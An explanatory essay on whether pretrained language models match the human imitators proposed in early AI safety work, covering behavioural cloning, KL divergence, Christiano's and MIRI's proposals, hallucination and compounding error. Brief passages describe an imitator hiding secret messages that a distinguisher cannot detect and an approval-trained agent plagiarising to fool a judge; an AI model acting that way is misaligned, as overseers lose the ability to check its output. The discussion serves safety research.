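# Are pretrained language models the human imitators that early AI safety proposals assumed?

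## What are a human imitator and a next-token predictor?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. Engineers record a person doing the task and train the system to do what the person did in the same circumstances. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, also start by learning from a record of what people have done. That record is text, mostly from the web, and the models are trained to predict how each text continues.

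In the mid-2010s, some years before pretrained language models existed, several AI safety researchers proposed building agents that copy a human. They reasoned that such an agent would not do anything the human wouldn't do. A human imitator is a system whose purpose is to output what a given human would do in the same situation. A next-token predictor is a model trained to assign high probability to the next piece of text, given the text before it. A single system could be both, since the first term describes a system's purpose and the second its training.

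### Learning from a demonstrator

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes an early and very literal human imitator. ALVINN was a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van using input from a video camera and a laser rangefinder. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. ALVINN learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver. The person whose behaviour a learning system copies, in this case the driver, is called the demonstrator.

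*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a common way to collect training data for imitation learning. A person controls a robot or a simulated character with a keyboard or joystick, and at every time step the software records the situation and the action the person took, but not their reasons for taking it. From these pairs of situations and actions, the system learns a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

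The simplest way to get a policy from the log is behavioural cloning. The training program takes a batch of recorded pairs and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did. If the road bent left and the driver turned left, "left" becomes a little more likely for similar images. After enough passes, the policy resembles the driver's habits, at least in situations the driver encountered. A well-known weakness of the method is that it has no data about other situations.

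Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that is higher when the system does better at the task. The system tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. This requires no demonstrator, but somebody has to write the reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives this as a main reason for preferring imitation, because in a task like grasping an object with a robot hand, the right behaviour is easy to show but hard to score. The difference also matters for safety, because training on a reward can produce any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that no person would have shown and that the reward's author did not foresee. Behavioural cloning uses no reward, and its only target is what a human did.

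In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016), one of the researchers behind the early safety proposals, classed most of machine learning as some kind of imitation, because object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copy translators. He named reinforcement learning as the main exception. He worried that imitating systems might stop working as they were scaled up and give way to something else, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

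### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of its training. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, lay it out, the model receives the opening of a real text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that in fact came next and computes a penalty, the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a text of T tokens the program averages the penalties,

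L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and p is the model's probability for it, given everything earlier. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

Take the sentence "I locked the door." and suppose that a half-trained model, starting from "I", produces these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability | Loss |
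|---|---|---|---|
| I | locked | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| I locked | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I locked the | door | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| I locked the door | . | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average is 1.80. Most of it comes from "locked", because almost anything can follow "I" alone. The program now adjusts the parameters so that all four probabilities rise slightly, taking probability away from tokens that did not occur. Each row starts from the true text, so the second row is the same even if the model gave "went" the highest probability in the first. During pretraining, the model never has to continue from its own predictions.

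Now suppose that 60 per cent of the writers in the training corpus who wrote "I locked the" continued with "door", 20 per cent with "car" and the rest with other words. Those three words alone don't reveal which continuation a given writer chose, so a model achieves the lowest average loss by matching the writers' frequencies, giving "door" a probability of 0.6 and "car" 0.2. A model that gave "door" a probability of 1 would incur an infinite loss the first time the next word was "car". Log loss therefore rewards matching the full distribution of what people write over predicting only the best or most common continuation.

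The standard measure of how far a model is from that match is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For two probability distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

and it is zero only when the two are identical. Its value depends on the order. If half of all writers put "door" and half "gate", while a model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from writers to model is 0.51 and the divergence from model to writers is 0.37. The average log loss equals a fixed amount, which reflects how varied human writing is, plus the divergence taken in the order writers-to-model. Pretraining can only shrink the second part. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the same link for imitation learning in general, with the demonstrator in the writers' place.

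A base model is the model that pretraining produces, before any further training. The term is now used a little loosely, because many developers add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as intermediate training on more specialised data, often including mathematics, code and instructions with answers. The base model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open release from the Allen Institute for AI, went through pretraining, midtraining and a further stage for handling long texts. A recent base model may therefore have trained on a fair amount of text that resembles a conversation with an assistant, so its behaviour can't be attributed to raw web text alone.

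### Generating text

A base model only outputs probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text and repeats. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, simplified to a vocabulary of four tokens, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program draws "all", it next runs the model on "So long and thanks for all". The same process can answer questions. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token and "Darwin" a likely one after it.

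The sampling temperature changes the tokens' probabilities before each draw. The model gives every token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the four probabilities in the example become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Above 1, the probabilities become more even. According to Jurafsky and Martin, lowering the temperature helps because each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that an unmodified draw picks one fairly often, which makes the sentence strange. They also say that always picking the most likely token makes the text bland and repetitive.

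Temperature matters for imitation because the output follows the proportions the model learned from its writers only at temperature 1. At 0.1, a word that 44% of writers would have chosen appears 95% of the time, so the words the other writers would have chosen rarely appear.

### Pretraining as behavioural cloning

The resemblance between the van and the language model is mathematically exact. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, whose effect is to add that token to the text. The demonstrator is then whoever wrote the text, and next-token prediction with the log loss is a special case of behavioural cloning. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula for cloning a policy that outputs probabilities, with a robot's movement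 in place of the token. Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that most language model training builds on imitation learning.

That is a fact only about the data format and the loss. ALVINN's camera recorded roughly the road that the driver saw. A web page records the writer's words but not the room the writer was in or the memories and purpose behind the words, so the "situation" in the log is only a small part of the writer's actual situation. Roboticists face a version of this problem when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks, as Rohatgi and colleagues mention, and with text this is normally the case.

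Three differences between a pretrained model and the imitator of the early proposals matter most for safety. The first is that the training loss scores the probabilities the model assigns to existing text and doesn't measure how the model behaves when it runs on its own output. ALVINN's training had the same limitation, so this is a difference from the ideal imitator more than from other behavioral clones. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would avoid the problem, because its text would have exactly the same distribution as its sources. Real models are imperfect, and it is far from obvious that being good at predicting people means having their skills.

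A pretrained model's demonstrators are also many and unknown, whereas the proposals assumed a trusted operator, someone known, chosen and well-meaning. C4, a filtered web corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has 156 billion tokens and seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Dolma, another corpus they describe, has three trillion tokens and includes social media. Nobody chose the writers individually, and they are not a fair sample of humanity, because people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

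The people being imitated do not always behave well. Santana says behavioural cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, while Foster and colleagues insist that their demonstrator can be anyone. These accounts mostly don't conflict, because the algorithm copies a bad driver as readily as a good one, and the assumption matters only if somebody wants the copy to drive well. Web text contains abuse, fraud and errors, and developers filter it with mixed results. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the filters wrongly flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English, and models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

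### The task, the text and the finished system

A claim such as "language models imitate humans" can be about the training task, the text a model produces, or a product made by training the model much further, and it may be true of only some of these.

A model's training task does not determine how the model works inside. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with curved, helix-like structures in a six-dimensional space, which is nothing like looking up word frequencies. This is good evidence against inferring that a model merely predicts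 because it was trained to predict, but it does not show that a model trained on human text must work like a human inside.

If a base model continues a con artist's letter in the same style, the sample shows that such a continuation was likely in that context, but not that the model has a con artist's aims.

Post-training is everything done after pretraining to produce the finished system. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, which is again imitation, but of chosen demonstrators, and reinforcement learning, which is not imitation. How much post-training changes a model can depend on the recipe, and one base model can be made into several different models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares open base models with their post-trained versions, including three made from a single Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion parameters. The developers made one for explicit reasoning, another for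 conversation, and a third by applying reinforcement learning directly, without first fine-tuning on example answers.

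## What did the early proposals assume an imitator would be?

The researchers who first proposed human imitators as a route to safe AI had a finished system in mind and were fairly specific about whom it should copy and how. Most of their ideas go back to essays in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano and the researchers who followed him also raised several of the main objections to imitation.

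### The copycat

Christiano called the simplest human imitator a copycat. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, which probably dates from 2015, he describes it as an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano liked the argument because it is simple and rules out most catastrophes at once. Nobody has to foresee each way the system could go wrong or write down everything that people value.

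But a user isn't a robot or a computer program, so it isn't obvious what the user "would do" in the system's situation. Christiano proposed that the user operate the system by remote control, sending the same kinds of commands that the system will later output, while the system learns to predict those commands. The user will often know things that the system's sensors don't pick up. Suppose a user steering a household robot hears a kettle boil and sends the robot to the kitchen, but the robot has no microphone. The system has to predict the trip from what its camera shows, and the best it can do is give the trip some probability at that time of day. Christiano expected such gaps to simply become part of the prediction problem.

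Users may also be bad at the task. Robotic control systems could already do things that a person steering a robot by hand would find very difficult, and Christiano expected this problem to get worse. He suggested that the system copy a human helped by another AI. One AI might handle basic motions while the human combines them into a complex task, producing training data for a second AI that learns to combine them. The demonstrator is then the human together with the first AI, and the pair may be more capable than any unaided person.

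Another objection was that predicting a human seems a roundabout way to get something done. Christiano replied that a system can use any tool that helps with prediction, such as a planning algorithm to work out which plan a person will follow. An imitator could therefore have goal-directed parts, even though its only purpose is to imitate.

Despite these answers, Christiano judged the copycat "ultimately seriously flawed" because a machine can't exactly copy a person at anything complicated, and it is unclear which inexact copy would be best.

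### Meeting halfway

Christiano published a possible way around this problem on 19 September 2015. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human makes imitation easier by doing the task in a way the machine can manage. He had in mind AI systems that are powerful in some respects but worse than humans in others, so they might be able to manipulate a user without being able to imitate one.

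The scheme builds on generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014 in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each network improves by training against the other. Christiano's version has three participants: Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI system learning the task; and Eva, a second AI system that acts as evaluator.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, which might be writing an explanatory document of a given quality. Hugh always completes it.
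2. Eva receives both outputs and guesses which came from Hugh and which from Arthur.
3. Training changes Arthur so that Eva more often takes its output for Hugh's. Hugh also changes how he works, so that Eva more often takes his output for Arthur's.
4. They repeat this until Eva can't tell the two apart, or until Hugh can't do the task while passing for Arthur, or Arthur can't pass for Hugh.

Nobody needs to formally define success at the task. Christiano assumes Eva can learn to tell a completed task from a failed one. Hugh never fails, so if Arthur were failing, Eva could use that to tell them apart. If she can't, Arthur must be succeeding.

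Unlike the human in ordinary imitation, Hugh tries to behave in ways the AI can copy. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to do so. Eva might learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Under a very similar imitation method from 2004, training could then push the AI to chase stars it will never reach, and it would score very few points even if it could have scored as well as the human. In Christiano's scheme, Hugh finds out Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, while still scoring as highly as he can. Eva then has to learn another way to tell the players apart, and the process repeats.

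Arthur can learn a task this way only if it falls within what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, moving is outside the intersection, even though both can do it. More formally, the scheme fails if Eva can learn to sort all the ways of doing the task into a set H, labelled "Hugh", and a set A, labelled "Arthur", such that Hugh can't learn any method in A and Arthur can't learn any method in H.

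Playing the full game for every decision would take too much human labour, so the system would normally carry out Arthur's action x without it. Occasionally, at random or when another system flags a possible error, the system pauses before carrying out x. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x, consults Eva about how Eva will judge, and produces his own action x′. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which one is Hugh's. A correct guess scores 1 for Eva and −1 for Arthur, and a wrong guess reverses the scores. Arthur has to choose every action as if this check were about to happen.

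Christiano thought that carefully engineered catastrophes were much less likely under this scheme, because all the effort to achieve something in the world comes from Hugh. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, Eva can also tell that it came from Arthur, since Hugh would be very unlikely to take it. The scheme's safety therefore depends heavily on Eva. Training doesn't remove a harmful difference that Eva can't detect, and Hugh needs to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them. The resulting system can also do only what both Hugh and Arthur can do. Making full use of Arthur's abilities would take further rounds in which earlier AIs help Hugh, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

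### Robust human imitation

In July 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI act in its operators' interests, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda with human imitation as one of its eight topics. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues credit Christiano with a strong influence on this topic, so their interest in imitation isn't independent support for his.

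They began from the difficulty of writing a complete objective for a general-purpose AI by hand. Their list of topics also included how to build systems that stop and consult a human operator when the training data doesn't settle what to do. They asked what would happen if consulting the operator became the system's entire objective. The system would then aim to "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think about it. They argued that if a system pursued this objective correctly, the outcome should be no worse than if the trusted human had had access to the system's capabilities.

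ALVINN copied what a driver did, whereas this system has to work out what someone would have done after thinking for a while, which they may never have done. Taylor and colleagues noticed that a carelessly written objective could reward drastic ways of finding out, such as operating on the trusted human's brain.

To make the problem precise, they imagine a system that receives a series of questions in ordinary language and should answer each one as one particular human would. The training data is a large set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each containing a question x and that human's answer y. They ask how to train the system with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers reliably. This system resembles a language model much more than a robot does, because its input and output are both text. But all the answers in its training data come from one known person, who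 was replying to exactly the question recorded.

Taylor's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, published on Arbital, compares two ways of training such a system. One is adversarial training, in which a second system, the distinguisher, tries to tell the imitator's answers from the human's. This can expose failures. If the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can check the solutions and spot the imitator. But the imitator may also differ from the human in important ways that are hard to detect. For example, if the human always produces photographs of cat drawings, the imitator could produce similar photographs with secret messages hidden in them. If the distinguisher can't find the messages, they don't lower the imitator's score.

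The alternative, which Taylor called retrodiction, is to have the imitator output a probability distribution over answers and to score it by the log probability of the answer the human gave. This score is the log loss from pretraining with the sign reversed, applied to whole answers. Retrodiction avoids the problem of hidden messages, because any probability the imitator gives to doctored photographs leaves less for the ones the human produces. But a poor score might mean that the imitator can't solve Sudoku or just that human answers are hard to predict, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A machine that can efficiently imitate a person also may not be able to efficiently assign a high probability to what the person did. Developers later pretrained language models by what is in effect retrodiction, so these drawbacks apply to them too.

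Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine as an engineer would or answering mathematical questions as a topologist would. To imitate the engineer, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. They also saw that an adversarial set-up could unintentionally fall short, because a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content would train the imitator only to write grammatical answers. Christiano agreed that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means, and in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he called this the key problem with mimicry. He didn't expect the problem to become radically worse as AI systems improved, and he noted that researchers were already working on it.

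Machine learning at the time gave these proposals some support. In February 2016, Christiano called imitation "a dominant training paradigm", although few researchers thought of their work that way. Speech transcription systems, for instance, copied human transcribers. Even in reinforcement learning, some researchers were turning to imitation because good rewards were hard to write. Researchers usually trained game-playing programs to maximize a score, but they had recently trained one to play Go by copying experts.

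Taylor and colleagues made a similar point about image recognition and captioning. They added that, as far as they knew, nobody had worked out which human imitation tasks a system could perform with some guarantee. Labeling a photograph as a person would is also a far smaller task than reproducing an engineer's work on a jet engine. The successes of 2016 showed that imitation was practical for short outputs of a fixed kind, but not whether it would work for harder tasks.

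### Approval instead of imitation

Around the same time, Christiano was proposing approval-directed agents, which are easy to confuse with imitators. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the research agenda, puts work on imitation under the heading of act-based agents, which base their behaviour on their users' short-term preferences. Approval-directed agents also fit that description, but they learn from a human's ratings instead of demonstrations. The agent acts, the human rates the action, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. The agent's target is therefore what a trusted human would have approved of, given time to consider, rather than what that human would have done, which is an imitator's target.

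Suppose developers want an AI to write novels. An imitator of an honest novelist learns to write what the novelist would write, so a faithful copy wouldn't plagiarise. An approval-directed agent learns to write what a human judge rates highly, so it might earn a high rating by lightly rewriting an existing book if the judge doesn't recognise the original. Taylor and colleagues use plagiarism to show that an overseer can be cleverer than the system and still miss a bad action, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

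Approval also has an advantage, because a human can approve of an action that no human would have thought of or could have performed. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested that approval was better for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool their users, and that imitation was better for very powerful systems, which can copy a human successfully.

### Imitating a human who consults the imitator

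Christiano's idea of copying a human who has an AI assistant grew into a proposal called imitative amplification. Hubinger (2020) describes one version of it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, but warns that its supporters might describe it differently. Let M be the model in training and H a human. In the procedure Amp(M), which Hubinger calls the amplification operator, H answers a question with access to M. Developers train M to imitate the answers Amp(M) produces, then repeat the process with the improved M.

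Suppose H is asked whether a town should build a second bridge. H splits this into smaller questions about traffic, cost and the river bed, gives them to M and combines the answers. At first M helps little, so H does nearly all the work. But training brings M closer to giving H's final answers by itself, so in the next round H can delegate questions of roughly that difficulty and take on a harder one. M can also take H's place in a fixed share of cases, or more often when it is confident.

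With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would imitate what Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is a huge tree of humans who answer questions by asking more humans other questions. Hubinger hopes that such a system is safe because it consists entirely of people, whose conduct the developers can control. He adds that its safety probably depends heavily on which humans they use and how those humans answer. Its usefulness depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. If some tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the method will do worse than other AI systems on those tasks.

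Hubinger was more hopeful than Taylor and colleagues had been four years earlier. He thought imitating human language would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work, such as general-purpose decision-making, though not for fine motor control. But he didn't assume that a model trained to imitate would be trying to imitate, so he combined amplification with regular inspections, in which a human examines M with help from an earlier version of it.

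Cohen (2019) had made a simpler proposal the year before, asking in *Just Imitate Humans?* whether imitation alone might be enough. His demonstrators are a group of people in a house with a computer. The developers show them images, videos and audio files, and they respond at the keyboard. The group can be made up of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Whatever they type is an action, and everything the computer presents between actions is an observation. The learner starts from a set of possible policies, assumed to include the group's true one, and picks the most probable policy given the record. Once the developers are satisfied, they freeze it. Cohen described this for a computer with unlimited power and accepted that a real system would need approximations.

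He wanted to run a very large number of these imitations at much faster than human speed and have them prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. He thought running the frozen policy would be safe, given a long enough record. Commenters doubted that accurate human imitations would arrive in time, because a dangerous AI wouldn't need to model people in such detail. Cohen and Hutter later argued more broadly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

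Cohen's learner has nearly the same task as a next-token predictor, because it predicts what a group of people will type from what came before. But its data is much more complete, because most of what the group responds to reaches them through the computer and is recorded, even if their conversations away from the computer are not.

### The assumptions behind the proposals

None of these proposals lists its assumptions, but the claim that an imitator won't do anything its human wouldn't do requires at least five. These assumptions partly overlap. A perfectly faithful copy, used only in situations that the demonstrations cover, would stay within the range of what its demonstrator does. Staying within that range is still a separate assumption, because a copy can be very good on average and occasionally do something that no human would.

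1. *The demonstrator is known and trusted.* Each proposal has a particular user, overseer or group in mind. The trust has to stretch a long way, because the comparison that Taylor and colleagues make is with a trusted human who has the AI system's capabilities. Someone who behaves well with ordinary means might not behave well with those.

2. *The demonstrations come from the situation in which people will use the system.* Remote control is one way to arrange this, but it can break down over a long series of decisions. On 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) was answering the claim that a system built on predictions of a human fails catastrophically only if the predictions are inaccurate or the human process would have failed too. He replied that this holds only if the human's behaviour stays the same. If the system has handled the last 99 questions by prediction, a real person who steps in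 for the next one has never seen them. Someone who had answered all 99 would remember them and might respond differently.

3. *The copy is faithful.* The authors had different standards for this. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Eva's test is weaker, since it requires only that one evaluator can't find a difference. A good average log loss is weaker in another way, because it leaves room for serious errors in rare situations.

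4. *The output stays within the human range.* This is about conduct more than skill. Many AI safety researchers had ignored mimicry because they thought that it could never take a system beyond human level. Christiano disagreed, because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, and he thought that the result could "radically exceed human capabilities". What has to hold is that each action is one the demonstrator, with whatever help was available, would have taken.

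5. *Training has no other objective.* In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, nobody trains Arthur for performance or for any effect on the world, only for success in the guessing game. Later versions relaxed this. One that Hubinger describes trains the model on imitation and, at the same time, on reducing the probability of catastrophe as judged by a human with the model's help. Christiano himself considered falling back on maximisation, for example by training a system to earn high ratings for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. That might make for a more useful system, but training on a second objective can teach it to do things that its demonstrator never would.

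## What happens when the imitator cannot copy the human exactly?

Christiano's main objection to his own copycat proposal was that a machine will rarely copy a human exactly. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he uses a small example to show how badly an inexact copy can turn out.

### The block-stacking robot

A person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds each time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

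A robot that always fails does what the person does in 5% of trials. One that always stacks slowly never does what the person does, because the person never takes 10 seconds. Slow stacking is also easier to tell from the real thing, since a single 10-second success gives the robot away. The KL divergence ranks the two options the same way if it is taken in the order robot-to-human, which averages over what the robot does:

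- always failing: 1 · ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms)
- always stacking slowly: 1 · ln(1 / 0) = infinity

Mixing the two doesn't help, because any slow stacking makes the divergence infinite. So the best imitation by all these standards is to fail every time.

The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. Christiano concluded that when an imitator's abilities differ from the human's, there is no guarantee that it will do only what the human would do. He added that nobody should want that guarantee, because in this example it would forbid slow stacking, the one useful thing the robot can do. How such a system behaves depends on how it approximates an objective it can't meet.

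### The order used in pretraining

Pretraining minimises the human-to-model divergence. This averages over what the human did, so the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the human did. This divergence can't rank the robot's options, because the robot can't stack quickly and so everything it can do scores infinity. A language model can give some probability to any string of tokens, so it can always start the sentence a knowledgeable writer would start, whether or not it can finish it correctly.

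In an invented example with the same proportions, a bookkeeper uses a calculator to multiply large numbers. She writes the correct product in 95% of her entries and "skip" in the other 5%. A model trained on her entries can't multiply numbers this large, but it can narrow each product down to 100 equally likely candidates.

| What the model does | KL, model-to-human | KL, human-to-model |
|---|---|---|
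| Always writes "skip" | 3.0 | infinite |
| Writes "skip" in 5% of entries and a random candidate in the rest | infinite | 4.4 |

Training in the model-to-human order would produce a model that always gives up, like the robot. Pretraining produces one that gives up exactly as often as the bookkeeper did and, in 94% of entries, writes a wrong number in her usual format. The pretrained model spreads its probability over everything she might have written, including things it can't do well.

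Cohen, who had proposed imitating a group of people in a house, didn't see why a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fail here. Such a predictor minimises the human-to-model divergence, so he expected it to learn as much of what the human can do as it is able to. He thought that wanting the robot to stack slowly amounted to wishing for a safe AI that solves tasks, which would be better than an imitator if someone could build it.

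The bookkeeper example partly supports Cohen. A predictor doesn't end up failing every time, and more data or a larger network may narrow the 100 candidates to one, so that the model is right whenever the bookkeeper is. But Cohen accepted that an imitator could fail if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly, and every real language model has at least one of these problems on some subjects.

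### Hallucination as failed imitation

A writer who has read a paper cites it. A model trained on that writer's pages learns where a citation belongs but may not learn which paper to cite. It could omit the citation or indicate that the source is unknown, but writers who have read the paper seldom do either. So the model produces a plausible citation to a paper that may not exist. Plausible falsehoods in a model's output are usually called hallucinations.

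*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the general mechanism. Let h stand for something the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The model's probability for an output x is then an average over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

Drawing from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value for h and then acting as confidently as a human who had observed it. Nothing in the output reveals the guess. In theory, developers could prevent this failure by putting everything the human knew into the model's context, but people leave too much unsaid for that to be practical. A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it will imitate the demonstrator by collecting information it doesn't need and then deciding just as badly. The post treats this second mismatch as less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the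 model.

A guess can also mislead the model that made it. In the training text, a named source is good evidence that the writer has read it. Once a model has invented a source, the name becomes part of the text it is continuing, so it writes what someone who had read the source would write, perhaps a summary. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes such cases as delusions, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. They arise when something hidden from the agent influenced both the demonstrator's actions and the observations. The paper proposes training the agent to treat its own actions as choices, which carry no information about hidden facts. It also notes that the problem may be minor in many domains.

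Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. They also asked an open model for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a wrong date in each of three attempts. The models they tested were finished products, but the theory starts with base models and shows that pretraining would lead to such errors even if the training text contained none.

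Some models never err. One that always outputs "I don't know" doesn't, and neither does one that recites error-free training documents word for word, but both are poor matches for the distribution of human text. To find out what a good match must do, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. They give it a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count it as answering "valid" whenever it assigns a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible false statements. They then prove that

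err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the fraction of the model's output that is false, err_class is how often the classifier is wrong, V and E are the sets of valid and incorrect statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated at that threshold. For birthdays, every correct date has 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and δ is small, at least about 29% of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

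Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the log loss, and training tends to make such improvements. A base model that avoided errors on facts it couldn't learn would therefore have to be badly calibrated. The theory also gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

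One source calls cloning miscalibrated and another says pretraining produces calibrated models, but they are measuring different things. The bookkeeper's model gives each candidate number a probability of about 1%, which is accurate. A reader sees only one number drawn from those probabilities, and it looks as certain as one the bookkeeper wrote.

Hallucinations differ from copied errors. A model that repeats a popular misconception is imitating its sources well. But few people who wrote about dissertations made up titles, so a model that invents one has left the range of human behavior because it failed to imitate its sources, not because it copied a bad example.

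Kalai and colleagues think finished systems can avoid hallucinating by learning to say "I don't know". They think hallucinations persist partly because of how models are tested. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always maximised the expected score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. With a 90% threshold, the model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

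Some recent models also do something equivalent to stacking the blocks slowly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, one. Hardly anyone who can read would write out that much reasoning to count the Ds in a short word, so an imitator held strictly to human behaviour wouldn't either.

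### Compounding error

A copy may also get worse the longer it runs. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, and the car ends up nearer the verge than the human ever drove. The record of the human's driving doesn't show what to do there, so the next error is more likely and may be larger. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how quickly such errors can add up. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the chance of an error at each step in situations the human encountered. If the copy recovers from each error at once, the expected number of errors is Tε, which is 0.1 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. If a single error can leave it unable to recover, the expected total can grow as T²ε, which is 10 for the same values.

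The figure of 10 is an upper bound. An informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more exact number. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a system that never recovers gets all T − t + 1 steps from that point wrong. Multiplying the two and summing over all 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected errors, still nearly fifty times the number with recovery. The same paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the demonstrator during training. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, which lowers the bound to Tε in tasks where recovery is possible.

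Language models generate text from their own earlier output, so they could have the same problem. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of being an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula assumes errors are independent, but they aren't when a model looks back over its own output. The paper also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

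Errors that aren't independent can also make matters worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

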